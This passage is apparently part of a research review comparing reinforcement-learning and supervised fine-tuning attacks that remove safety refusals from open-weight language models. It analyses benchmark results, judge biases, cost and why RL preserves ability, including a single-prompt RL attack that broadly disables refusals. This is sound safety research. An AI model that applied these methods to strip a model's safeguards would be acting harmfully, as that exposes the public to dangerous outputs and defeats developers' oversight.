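Liu and colleagues compare Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after each kind of attack. They measure sequence entropy, which they describe as the diversity of the model's responses.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | 2.63 | 1.98 |
| After a supervised attack | 2.96 | 2.36 |
| After an RL attack | 3.15 | 2.51 |

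Entropy on harmful prompts rose after both attacks, and more after the RL attack. Liu and colleagues explain this as a move from fixed refusal templates, which vary little, to harmful answers, which vary more. *Safety Instincts* (2025) offers some support, having found that aligned models' refusals had lower average entropy than their harmful outputs. It suggests that safety training concentrates probability on a few learned refusal patterns. However, it discusses harmful outputs from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals without retraining it, and attributes their high entropy to a conflict between trained refusals and unfamiliar content. Retraining might remove that conflict, which could shrink the gap.

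The explanation fits Liu and colleagues' figures less well. Before any attack, the model refused almost all the harmful prompts, yet its entropy was higher on them than on the ordinary prompts. If stock refusals kept entropy low, it should have been lower on the harmful prompts. The RL attack also raised entropy by nearly the same amount on both kinds of prompt, 0.52 on the harmful ones and 0.53 on the ordinary ones, although the model had little reason to refuse the ordinary prompts even before the attack. The supervised attack raised it by 0.33 and 0.38, respectively.

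Liu and colleagues suggest that RL exposed the model to diverse data and so improved its general performance. A simpler reading is that both attacks made the model's output more varied everywhere, and that losing the refusals had little further effect that this measure could detect. The RL objective also included a small term that directly encourages entropy, which may account for part of the rise after the RL attack but cannot explain the rise after the supervised one.

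The paper gives neither a formula nor a unit for sequence entropy, so it is also unclear what the numbers measure. If they are entropies of complete answers in nats, 2.63 corresponds to about 14 equally likely answers and the 1.98 on ordinary prompts to about 7, which seems very few for prompts that include open-ended writing tasks. If they are averages per token, 2.63 means the model was choosing among the equivalent of about 14 equally likely tokens at each step, which seems too many for stock refusals. The figures are therefore not comparable with Feng and colleagues' averages. The direction of change within the table is still informative, but it comes from one model, measured at the end of training.

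### What to measure during an attack

The closest evidence on how entropy changes during an attack comes from supervised training. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems mixed with harmful examples and tested it after each pass through the data. As training went on, the model answered fewer harmful prompts safely and gave less probability to "safety tokens", which help to trigger a refusal or another safe response. If a token's probability starts near 1, lowering it raises entropy at first. But entropy also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among other tokens, and an RL attack could change these probabilities differently.

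To settle the question, researchers would need to save copies of a model at regular points in an RL attack and sample many answers from each copy to harmful requests that were not in the training data. A classifier other than the reward model would then label each answer as a refusal or as compliance. *ENVS* measures entropy over categories in a similar way. It drew eight samples at each of 54 held-out states and grouped them by type of action and position on the screen, not by exact tokens. Eight samples would be too few here, because a model that complies 2% of the time would refuse all eight times in 85% of cases. It takes about 150 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one compliant answer.

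The entropy of the choice between complying and refusing has to be calculated separately for each request and then averaged. If a model always complies with half of the requests and always refuses the other half, pooling the answers gives an entropy of 0.693 nats, even though the entropy for each request is zero.

Researchers could use the same samples to measure the length and per-token entropy of refusals and compliant answers separately, to find out whether a change in entropy came from the choice between refusing and complying, the wording or the length. They should also measure the entropy of the first few tokens separately, since these often determine whether the model refuses.

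A control run with the same algorithm but a harmless reward would show how much entropy changes in RL training anyway. Neither run should include an entropy bonus. In both runs, entropy should also be measured on prompts unlike those in the training data, because the effect may vary between prompts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that, in reasoning training, the entropy of the prompts themselves fell faster for prompts from the training domain than for others.

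If RL attacks work by lowering entropy, the entropy of the choice between refusing and complying should fall from the earliest checkpoints onwards. If the two-outcome model is right, this entropy should rise on each request until the model complies about half the time, then fall. For requests that the model already complied with more than half the time before the attack, entropy would only fall, so the results should list those requests separately.

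## Do RL attacks beat supervised attacks at the same cost?

Feng and colleagues compared the two attacks using similar amounts of compute. RL left a model's general abilities almost intact, while a supervised attack that made the same model about as harmful nearly halved its score in school mathematics. That difference in ability is far too large to be chance. RL's advantage in harmfulness is smaller and depends on the benchmark. Both advantages may be partly due to the weak answers used as training data in the supervised attack.

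### Harmfulness and ability on one chart

An attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable enough to give useful answers. To compare attacks, we can plot each attacked model as a point, with harmfulness on one axis and retained ability on the other. One attack dominates another if it does at least as well on both axes and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the attacks that no other attack dominates. Among these attacks, a more harmful model always retains less ability.

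Here are four invented attacks on the same model:

| Attack | Harmful score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 80 |
| B | 45% | 60 |
| C | 40% | 55 |
| D | 46% | 79 |

Without D, the frontier is A and B, because B beats C on both axes. D dominates both B and C, but not A, which keeps one more point in maths. If D were an RL attack and the others supervised, RL would have pushed the frontier outwards, but A would still be on it.

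A few runs can show that one attack dominates another, but they can't establish the best possible supervised frontier, because someone might later train a better supervised attack.

### The matched comparison

Feng and colleagues attacked three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, which have roughly 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both attacks used harmful requests from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a public data set built for safety research, and the supervised attack also trained on the data set's unsafe answers. They ran the supervised attack on each model at three strengths and the RL attack once.

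Both attacks ran on the same two GPUs. Supervised training took 1.00 GPU hours for the 3B model, 1.50 for the 7B and 1.83 for the 8B, while RL took 1.33, 1.67 and 1.83. RL therefore took a third longer on the smallest model and the same time on the largest. Both attacks used far less compute than published projects that turned a raw pre-trained model into an assistant, which took 500 to 2,560 GPU hours, though not all on the same hardware.

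These figures leave out the work of preparing the answers for the supervised attack and the scoring model for RL, both of which Feng and colleagues could take from earlier work. Their paper also gives two sizes for the supervised dataset, 4,000 harmful requests in the main text and 15,000 pairs of requests and answers in an appendix. The number of training steps fits the smaller figure, but if the larger one is right, the two attacks did not use the same data.

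The harmful scores come from two sets of requests, HarmBench (400 requests) and StrongREJECT (313). To measure ability, the researchers used 500 problems from GSM8K, 500 harder competition problems from MATH, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. The results for the 7B model show the pattern most clearly:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Harmful score on HarmBench | GSM8K accuracy |
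|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | 7.75% | 89.4% |
| Strongest supervised run | 44.00% | 49.4% |
| RL run | 45.00% | 89.2% |

The RL run outperforms the strongest supervised run, but almost entirely because of GSM8K, the last column. The RL model solved 446 of the 500 GSM8K problems and the supervised model solved 247. One point on HarmBench is four requests out of 400, which is less than the sampling error of about 2.5 points for a single score near 45%.

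Other RL algorithms gave similar results. The four that Feng and colleagues tried on the 7B model produced HarmBench scores between 42.75% and 45.50%. The strongest supervised run also scored within that range, so on this benchmark RL made the model about as harmful as strong supervised training did.

RL raised the harmful scores of all three models by a wide margin:

| Model | HarmBench, before and after RL | StrongREJECT, before and after RL |
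|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 13.75% → 45.75% | 9.27% → 75.52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.75% → 45.00% | 5.75% → 78.59% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 21.50% → 56.50% | 20.13% → 83.71% |

RL preserved ability better than supervised attacks, with one exception. On the 3B model, the mildest supervised run scored 64.2% on MATH, against 63.6% after RL and 65.4% before any attack. The gap between the two attacks is only three problems in 500, so it may well be noise. On these scores, RL made the model more harmful than that supervised run did but preserved slightly less of its MATH accuracy.

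### Where the headline averages come from

Feng and colleagues summarise their comparison in two averages: a "25.2% smaller performance drop" on general tasks and a 50.1% improvement on WMDP-evil, a test of expert harmful questions. Both averages can be reproduced from their results, but only by comparing RL with the middle of the three strengths of supervised attack.

At that strength, the supervised models lost 25.5% of their original scores on average, and the RL models lost 0.4%. The difference is about 25.2 percentage points, allowing for rounding. The published wording understates the result, because the RL models' loss was about 98% smaller than the supervised models' loss.

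However, the gap ranges from 3.5 points against the mildest supervised runs to 32.6 against the strongest. The small gap does not refute the claim, because the mildest runs also produced less harmful models. The fairest comparison is between attacks that do similar harm, such as those that produced the two attacked 7B models in the first results table.

The 50.1% figure is the average of three gains: 18%, 25% and 107%. One model accounts for more than two thirds of the total, so the median of 25% is a better guide to a typical gain.

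### A repeat with fewer trainable parameters

The supervised runs may have done so much damage because they could change every parameter. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 7B model, this time with two strengths of supervised training and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones.

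| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with LoRA | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | 7.75% | 5.75% | 89.4% | 70.4% | 57.2% |
| Milder supervised run | 36.50% | 63.58% | 49.6% | 65.2% | 49.7% |
| Stronger supervised run | 41.00% | 66.45% | 35.0% | 37.8% | 41.6% |
| RL run | 45.00% | 77.64% | 87.8% | 73.2% | 55.9% |

Here the RL run beats both supervised runs in every column. The supervised runs show the trade-off along a Pareto frontier, since the stronger one leaves the model more harmful but less capable. RL leads the stronger supervised run by 11 points on StrongREJECT, or about 35 of the 313 requests, which is more than sampling error would easily produce. Its 4-point lead on HarmBench could be chance.

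All these margins of error account only for the choice and sampling of test answers. Measuring the variation between training runs would require repeating each attack several times with different random seeds. A gap of 38 points or more on GSM8K would almost certainly remain after accounting for that variation, but a gap of a few points on HarmBench might not.

### Do the scorer and the judge share biases?

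A judge that resembles the scoring function tends to favour the RL attack. Feng and colleagues report that, in extreme cases, RL produced answers that the scoring model rated highly but people did not consider dangerous. They therefore evaluated the attacked models with a different moderation model, BeaverDam-7B.

The scoring model that Feng and colleagues cite is not fully independent of BeaverDam-7B, because both learned from BeaverTails labels. *Representation Noising* (2024), a paper on a defence against supervised attacks, trained the scoring model on about 330,000 labelled pairs from BeaverTails. If the people who labelled the data set tended to call a certain kind of useless answer unsafe, both models could have learned the same bias, and RL would have exploited it.

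But the shared data could also help the supervised attack. That attack trains a model to imitate answers that BeaverTails marks as unsafe, and a judge trained on BeaverTails should easily classify such answers as unsafe. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

To choose a judge, the researchers had people label 480 model outputs and compared their labels with those of two moderation models. BeaverDam-7B agreed with people most closely when given the answer without the request. LlamaGuard-3, the other candidate, labelled many safe answers harmful. This is good evidence that BeaverDam-7B is reasonable overall, but it doesn't settle the objection about shared biases, which is that the judge may overrate answers from RL models more often than answers from supervised ones. Testing that would require counting its errors separately for each attack.

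Feng and colleagues also used a language model as a second judge, to rate from 0 to 10 how useful each answer would be to someone with the harmful aim. On StrongREJECT in the LoRA repeat, the supervised runs averaged 7.50 and 7.71, and the RL run averaged 9.59. This is some independent support for RL's advantage, because the second judge's standard did not come from BeaverTails labels.

It is also unclear why so many more HarmBench answers were rated above zero for usefulness than were judged unsafe. Before any attack, the 7B model's usefulness rating averaged 4.20 out of a maximum of 10, so at least 42% of its answers must have scored above zero, yet BeaverDam-7B judged only 7.75% unsafe. After the RL attack, the average was 9.04, so at least 90% of answers scored above zero, while the harmful score was 45%.

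One likely reason for the disagreement is that a quarter of HarmBench's 400 text requests ask for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics. None of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails covers copyright, so a model could comply with all these requests without raising its harmful score. That would cap HarmBench scores well below 100% in this study and narrow the differences between attacks. StrongREJECT would then be the better guide, and RL's lead is clearer there.

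### What WMDP-evil measures

General mathematics tests are a poor measure of whether an attacked model can help with a difficult harmful task, so Feng and colleagues built their own benchmark. They started from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Many of its questions are specialist ones that a student might ask, so aligned models usually answer them.

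To create WMDP-evil, the researchers had a language model rewrite each question so that the person asking states a harmful purpose, while the correct option stays the same. A second rewrite made the purpose more explicit, and the researchers kept only the questions that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. To score well, a model has to know the answer and be willing to give it.

| Model | WMDP-evil before an attack | After RL |
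|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16.50% | 49.97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.95% | 65.37% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 14.56% | 50.23% |

Before the attack, the models scored below 25%, the expected score from random guessing on four-option questions. They scored this low because they refused most of the questions and each refusal counts as a wrong answer, not because they had lost their knowledge of biology.

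Write $f$ for the share of questions that a model answers and $a$ for its accuracy on those. Its score is then

$$S=f\,a$$

On a sample of the original WMDP questions, the unattacked 7B model got 73.25% right in biology, 52.25% in chemistry and 50.33% in cybersecurity. If its accuracy on the rewritten questions it answers is in that range, its score of 14.95% means that it answered between 20% and 30% of them. A model with the same knowledge that answered every question would score between 50% and 73%, and the RL model scored 65.37%. The entire rise could therefore come from greater willingness to answer rather than new knowledge.

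The same ambiguity affects the comparison between attacks. In the LoRA repeat, the RL run scored 55.02% on WMDP-evil, while the milder supervised run scored 50.87% and the stronger one 49.32%. The supervised models may have refused more questions, or they may have answered as many and got more wrong. Separate figures for refusals and for accuracy on the answered questions would settle this. The RL score is 8% and 12% higher than the two supervised scores, a much smaller gap than one would expect from the headline average.

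### Can an attack add ability as well?

An experiment in an earlier version of the paper comes closer to measuring ability. Feng and colleagues trained the 7B model on harmful requests and original WMDP questions together, then tested it on held-out WMDP questions. Models rarely refuse the original questions, so accuracy on this test depends mostly on knowledge and reasoning.

| Accuracy on held-back WMDP questions | Before | Milder supervised run | Stronger supervised run | RL run |
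|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 73.25% | 67.49% | 69.01% | 77.95% |
| Chemistry | 52.25% | 54.86% | 50.00% | 61.75% |
| Cybersecurity | 50.33% | 47.12% | 50.66% | 67.16% |

RL improved accuracy in all three fields by 5 to 17 points, while supervised training mostly left it unchanged or lowered it. Supervised training on this mixture also left most refusals in place, scoring 10.5% to 17.5% on HarmBench, compared with at least 50% for RL. In the paper's comparison, supervised training on harmful requests alone had scored about 43%.

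The supervised runs learned from the correct options alone, while RL rewarded the model for reaching the correct option in an answer of its own. RL may have made the model better at working through multiple-choice questions of this kind, or at using partial knowledge it already had to choose an answer, without teaching it dangerous facts. The second explanation would fit with *DeepSeekMath*, which found that RL mostly promoted correct answers already among the model's likelier ones. A written test on the same subjects, without answer options, would help to tell these explanations apart.

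The two attacks used different data in this experiment too, with twice as many harmful requests in the supervised runs. The extra requests should have helped those runs remove refusals, so they cannot explain why the supervised runs did worse. However, the main comparison is better evidence about cost.

### How good were the supervised answers?

The most serious objection is that the supervised attack was trained on poor answers. Ji and colleagues generated the answers in BeaverTails with Alpaca-7B, an early chat model from 2023, using settings meant to produce variety. The answers in the 30,000-pair version, which Feng and colleagues used for supervised training, average about 61 words.

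An answer labelled "unsafe" may be of no use to an attacker. Ji and colleagues define harmlessness separately from helpfulness, and they count an answer as unsafe if it falls into any of 14 categories, which include offensive language and misinformation. A rude or false reply that gives no practical help can therefore be labelled unsafe. The labels are also noisy. Only one person judged each pair in the smaller version of the dataset, and when several people judged the pairs in the larger version, they agreed on the safety label about 82% of the time.

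So the supervised attack trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much stronger model than Alpaca-7B, to write like Alpaca-7B, including its brevity and errors, while RL let it keep its own way of writing. The examples in Feng and colleagues' paper fit this account. The supervised models mostly give a single short paragraph, sometimes with warnings or mistakes, and the RL models give long, structured answers.

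This affects the measures of harmfulness as well as those of ability. The judge of usefulness is told to give short answers low scores, so a model that has learned to write 61-word answers will do badly on that scale even if it never refuses. RL's higher rating does reflect greater danger, because a detailed answer is more dangerous than a vague one, but it is weaker evidence that rewards remove refusals better than examples do.

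Some of the loss in mathematics may have the same cause. In the LoRA repeat, the milder supervised run lost 40 points on GSM8K but only 5 on MATH. A model that had lost its mathematical ability would not normally fail at GSM8K's school problems while still solving most of the harder competition problems in MATH that it could solve before. Perhaps GSM8K's everyday word problems look more like the questions in BeaverTails, so the model gave the short answers it had just learned to give and left out the working it needed to get the right result. The stronger run also lost 33 points on MATH, so either the new style had spread to other kinds of question or a change of style is not the full explanation.

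Training on better answers would probably move the supervised frontier towards the RL result, though Feng and colleagues' experiments don't show how far. They show that RL works better than supervised training on this widely used public data set, but not that it would beat supervised training on answers as detailed and fluent as the attacked model's own. The narrower finding still matters to defenders because good harmful answers are hard to get, and someone who already has a model that writes them has less need to attack another.

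Researchers could test the objection with harmless data from BeaverTails. About 43% of the pairs in its smaller version are labelled "safe", and Alpaca-7B wrote those answers too. Researchers could train the same model on the safe pairs, with the same procedure and amount of data, and measure GSM8K accuracy again. If accuracy fell about as much as in the supervised attack, the damage would come from imitating a weaker model and not from learning to comply. If it fell much less, the poor quality of the answers would be a much less convincing explanation for RL's advantage.

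## Do other experiments confirm the advantage, and how far does it extend?

A second direct comparison, by Liu and colleagues, confirms that RL attacks remove refusals more fully than supervised attacks, at least on small open-weight models. It gives weaker support to the claim that RL attacks preserve more of a model's ability, because the supervised attack badly damaged only two of the five models. A larger study from Microsoft shows that RL attacks work on fifteen models, but it does not compare them with a supervised attack.

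### Five models and 64 prompts

Liu and colleagues attacked five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B, are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The reinforcement-learning and supervised attacks used the same 64 harmful prompts, drawn from 16 categories of harm. A language model without safety training wrote the answers for the supervised attack.

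The researchers then tested the models on 820 requests from two public sets, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. To measure ability, the researchers averaged accuracy over GSM8K and two simple classification tasks, and had GPT-4o-mini give answers to ordinary open-ended requests a utility score from 1 to 10.

| Average of five models | Attack success rate | Accuracy | Utility score |
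|---|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | 8.87% | 82.00% | 7.66 |
| After a supervised attack | 85.05% | 78.53% | 7.66 |
| After an RL attack | 96.01% | 83.26% | 7.72 |

RL had the higher success rate in all ten comparisons, which covered every model on both sets of requests, by 2 to 18 points. The smallest gaps could be due to chance, since Huang and colleagues, who ran each of their RL attacks three times, report margins of up to ±5.4 points on harmfulness. Chance is much less likely to explain why all ten results favour RL.

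The ability results are less uniform:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, supervised | Accuracy, RL | Utility score, supervised | Utility score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.28% | 66.13% | 80.93% | 7.44 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.00% | 67.43% | 75.32% | 7.79 | 7.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.93% | 87.73% | 88.40% | 8.08 | 8.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.33% | 82.83% | 82.73% | 6.96 | 7.30 |
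| Qwen3-8B | 88.47% | 88.53% | 88.93% | 8.02 | 7.81 |

The first two rows account for 96% of the total accuracy gap between the attacks. On the other three models the gap averages a third of a point. RL Pareto-dominates the supervised attack only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because on each of the other four models it does slightly worse on one of the two ability measures. Those deficits are tiny, so the results can reasonably be read as a tie on ability for three models and a clear win for RL on two.

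Average accuracy also rose after the RL attack, but only because of the DeepSeek model, which gained about 8 points under either attack. Without that model, the average falls by half a point after RL.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the most informative case, because Feng and colleagues' strongest supervised attack nearly halved its GSM8K score, while Liu and colleagues' supervised attack lowered its average accuracy by only 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues used far fewer examples, and a different model wrote the answers. Either difference could explain the smaller loss, and both support the suspicion that much of the damage in the earlier comparison came from that particular training data rather than from supervised training itself.

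### What the gap in attack success is made of

Most of the 11-point gap in attack success seems to come from supervised models complying only partially, rather than refusing. The average ratings were 4.81 out of 5 for the supervised attack and 4.94 for RL. If 85.05% of the supervised models' answers scored 5, the rest must have averaged about 3.7, well above the 1 that a plain refusal gets. Liu and colleagues also found, on reading the answers, that the supervised models often kept disclaimers or avoided a direct answer, while the RL models did not.

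Liu and colleagues describe their attack as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that usually refers to rewards a program can check, such as whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Their reward, however, is a rating by Qwen3, another language model. This is a problem for the measurement because the rating can be wrong, even though fixed settings make it repeatable. Liu and colleagues list the judge's biases as a limitation.

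The evaluation used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, but gave it the same written criteria. RL therefore trained the models on the criteria later used to score them, while the supervised attack imitated answers written without reference to those criteria. Changing the judge removes any advantage from fitting one model's quirks, but not the advantage from training on the criteria.

One measurement in the paper avoids this problem because it does not use the shared criteria. The researchers searched Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 80 AdvBench requests for refusal phrases. By that count, the attack success rate was 2.5% before training, 57.5% after the supervised attack and 100% after RL. A phrase search is crude, since it cannot distinguish a harmful answer from a useless one and may count an answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, but RL still leads by a wide margin on this measure.

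### Unequal computing

The RL attack used more computing than the supervised attack. In the main comparison, RL made 100 passes over the prompts and the supervised attack made 25, although an appendix lists 200 and 50. The difference in computing is larger than four to one, because each RL pass also requires generating and scoring several answers to every prompt.

More training passes did not help this supervised attack. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its success rate was about 84% in the main comparison and 73% after 100 passes, when RL reached 97%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted, learning the 64 examples too closely to generalise from them. An attacker with spare compute could use more examples instead of more passes, which the experiment did not test. The supervised attack was quicker at the start, so it may be more effective than RL when compute is limited enough.

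When the researchers repeated the comparison with LoRA, the gap in attack success grew, but the ability results became less favourable to RL. Attack success averaged 95.07% for RL and 64.26% for the supervised attack. Accuracy fell from 82.00% to 76.06% after RL, a substantial loss of about six points, and to 72.51% after the supervised attack. RL also had the lower utility score.

### Fifteen models and one prompt

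*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of RL attacks. The researchers, all at Microsoft, attacked fifteen models of 7 to 20 billion parameters from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. One version of the attack used RL on prompts from AdvBench, and the other used RL on a single prompt, which Microsoft describes as relatively mild, with no mention of violence, illegal activity or explicit content.

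Training on the single prompt weakened refusals far beyond that prompt's own category. Sorry-Bench tests refusals with ten requests in each of 44 categories. GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, originally complied with 13% of the requests, and with none in 25 of the categories. After training on the one prompt, it complied with 93%, and the lowest rate in any category was 60%. Compliance rose from 0% to 90% for requests about malware and from 0% to 70% for requests about terrorism. Ten requests are too few to compare one category with another, but the overall increase is clear. Refusal in this model seems to depend on something the categories share, which training on one category can weaken for all of them.

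In a further experiment, the researchers looked for that shared element by asking Gemma3-12B-It to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after the single-prompt attack. The mean rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 of the 100 requests got a lower one. The attacked model still rated most requests in the upper half of the scale, so it had not lost the ability to recognise harm. But its judgement had shifted along with its behaviour, which is some evidence against the idea that an attack disrupts only refusal. However, the ratings are also model outputs, and training that makes a model more permissive could change what it writes about harm without changing how it represents harm internally.

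The effect spread less to other categories of harmful content in image generation. In a safety-trained version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, RL on sexual prompts raised the rate of harmful sexual images from 56% to nearly 90%. The rates for violent and disturbing images rose by smaller amounts and less consistently. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a language model already has the relevant knowledge and only needs to stop refusing, while an image model may never have learned some of the harmful content.

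### Reading the overall score

To compare attacks, Russinovich and colleagues combined harmfulness and ability in one number:

$$\text{overall score}=\text{attack success rate}\times\frac{\text{ability after the attack}}{\text{ability before it}}$$

The score multiplies attack success, measured on five safety benchmarks, by the share of its original ability the model keeps, measured on six general benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-20B after the single-prompt attack, average success was about 84% and the model kept about 102% of its ability, so the score is about 85%. Multiplying the two penalises attacks that damage the model, but it hides whether a low score comes from low compliance or lost ability. A model that complies with every request at half its former ability scores 50%, the same as an undamaged model that complies half the time.

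| Attack | Average overall score | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| RL on AdvBench prompts | 81% | 15 |
| RL on one prompt | 79% | 15 |
| Abliteration | 69% | 15 |
| TwinBreak | 58% | 10 |

Abliteration finds and removes a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, and TwinBreak finds and deletes parameters related to safety. Neither is a supervised attack, so the table cannot show whether RL beats supervised attacks, although Huang and colleagues list the study as one of four showing that it does.

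A comparison with Abliteration, which edits the model directly, also cannot replace a comparison with a supervised attack. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) compared direct editing with jailbreak-tuning, a form of supervised attack, and found that the edited models kept more of their general helpfulness. If that held everywhere, an RL attack that beat editing would presumably beat supervised training too. But this inference combines two studies that used different models and tests, and the evidence that RL beats editing is weaker than it appears in the table.

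The weakness is that the researchers tuned the RL attack for each model family but used Abliteration models that other people had published, some of which were broken. The edited version of Ministral-3-14B-Instruct solved 1.7% of GSM8K problems, down from 84.8%, and did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The edited version of the 14B reasoning model was in a similar state. A third edited model, judging by its name, came from an older Ministral model than the one it was compared with.

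These failures account for most of the gap. Weighting every benchmark equally reproduces the published averages to within three points. Averaged this way over the eleven models outside the Ministral family, Abliteration and single-prompt RL both score about 80%, and RL on AdvBench prompts scores about 83%. Abliteration leads on both Qwen3 models. RL was more consistent across the full set, as the paper claims, but much of Abliteration's inconsistency comes from a few bad files.

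The broken models also reveal a fault in the harmfulness measure. Three of the five safety benchmarks used LlamaGuard-3 as the judge, and it marked 85% to 90% of the broken Ministral-3-14B-Instruct's answers as successful attacks. The judges for the other two benchmarks, Sorry-Bench and StrongREJECT, gave the same model 0% and 0.8%. LlamaGuard-3 apparently counts gibberish as harmful, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding that it labelled many safe answers harmful. The RL results still hold, because the models attacked with RL also scored between 76% and 98% on Sorry-Bench. They scored between 42% and 76% on StrongREJECT, which gives little credit to empty answers. After the single-prompt attack, GPT-OSS-20B scored 46% on StrongREJECT, half its 93% on Sorry-Bench.

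The ability averages also hide some large losses, so RL does not reliably preserve a model's abilities. After the single-prompt attack, the fifteen models kept about 97% of their general ability on average but only about 87% of their score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 58.6% to 25.0% on IFEval, and Qwen3-14B fell from 92.1% to 70.6% on GSM8K.

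### Three meanings of "efficient"

The studies all describe RL attacks as efficient or cheap, but they count different things.

| What is saved | Best direct comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Liu and colleagues | With the same 64 prompts, RL succeeded more often and needed no answers |
| Computing | Feng and colleagues | RL used the same GPU time as the supervised attack or up to a third more |
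| The model's abilities | Feng and colleagues | RL kept far more ability at similar harmfulness; Liu and colleagues found this clearly on two models of five |

The strongest case for RL is that it needs little data. Liu and colleagues still reached 89% attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ten prompts, and Russinovich and colleagues needed only one. These counts leave out the contribution of the judge, the model that scores answers. During training on a single "unlabelled" prompt, the attacked model writes many answers and the judge labels every one, so the information about what counts as compliance comes from the judge. An attacker with a capable judge therefore needs fewer prompts and written answers, but RL doesn't reduce the information that the training requires.

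Supervised attacks also need little data. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), a paper on a defence, cites Qi and colleagues' finding that ten examples can be enough. A proper comparison would reduce the number of prompts step by step for both attacks on the same model, but no study has yet done this.

The evidence shows no advantage for RL in the amount of computing needed. Feng and colleagues used roughly equal amounts for their RL and supervised attacks, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment RL used several times as much. Reported prices don't favour RL either. Huang and colleagues put the cost of their RL attack through Tinker, a commercial training service, at as little as $20, more than a hundred times the cost of Qi and colleagues' supervised attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models and services differ too much for the ratio to be meaningful, but both sums are too small to deter an attacker.

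### Independent tests and larger models

The finding that RL can remove refusals has been the easiest to reproduce. Feng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and the Microsoft group all attacked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using different prompts and judges, and each removed most of the model's refusals. Neither GSM8K accuracy nor Liu and colleagues' average accuracy fell by more than a fraction of a point. Huang and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-20B through Tinker. The model's harmful score, an average of a judge's ratings, rose from 0.17 to 67.69 on AdvBench and from 0.25 to 79.20 on HarmBench. They did not run a supervised attack for comparison.

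Unlike the Microsoft study, *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) applies RL, supervised training and Abliteration to the same aligned models, and draws the prompts for both kinds of training from the same source. However, its reward follows the one Liu and colleagues used, so it is not an independent check on their scoring method.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns model size. The direct comparisons by Feng and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues stop at 8 billion parameters, and the Microsoft study stops at 20 billion. OpenAI's gpt-oss study is good evidence that RL can remove refusals from bigger models, but it did not compare RL with supervised training. Developers' strongest models are much larger than any in these comparisons.

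Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models seem more robust to RL attacks, based on an experiment that mixed harmful prompts with a harmless card game. After the same attack, without any defence, harmful scores were 37.1 for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, 13.9 for the 4-billion version and 11.2 for the 8-billion one. However, the paper does not give the models' scores before the attack, so the larger ones may have started lower. The experiment also provides little evidence about models many times larger than 8 billion parameters.

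Model size could also change the comparison between the attacks in either direction. Harmful answers for a supervised attack that are as good as the model's own are harder to find when the model is more capable, which would favour RL. But if larger models also refuse more consistently, RL would take longer to start working.

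## Why do RL attacks damage the model's abilities less?

The most likely reason is that reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on answers it has just written, while a supervised attack trains it on text from another source. RL can therefore make the model comply often without changing much else about how it writes. Experiments on ordinary fine-tuning support this explanation fairly well. There is less direct evidence from attacks, and it consists mainly of KL measurements on one model.

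### The cost of someone else's wording

Training is on-policy when the current model generates the text it is trained on, and off-policy when the text comes from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the same model.

Suppose the customer-service model from the earlier example gives one of three informal replies 2% of the time. One trainer uses RL and rewards any informal reply. Another uses supervised training on examples that all say "Howdy, partner!", which the model almost never wrote before.

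| Reply | Before training | After RL | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal replies | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| "Hi there!" | 1.5% | 75% | 0% |
| "Hey!" | 0.49% | 24.5% | 0% |
| "Howdy, partner!" | 0.01% | 0.5% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 3.91 | 9.21 |

Both trained models now always reply informally, but the supervised one has moved more than twice as far from the original model. RL multiplied the probability of every informal reply by 50, as in Mroueh's idealised solution, so their relative proportions stayed the same. Supervised training also changed which informal reply the model gives most often.

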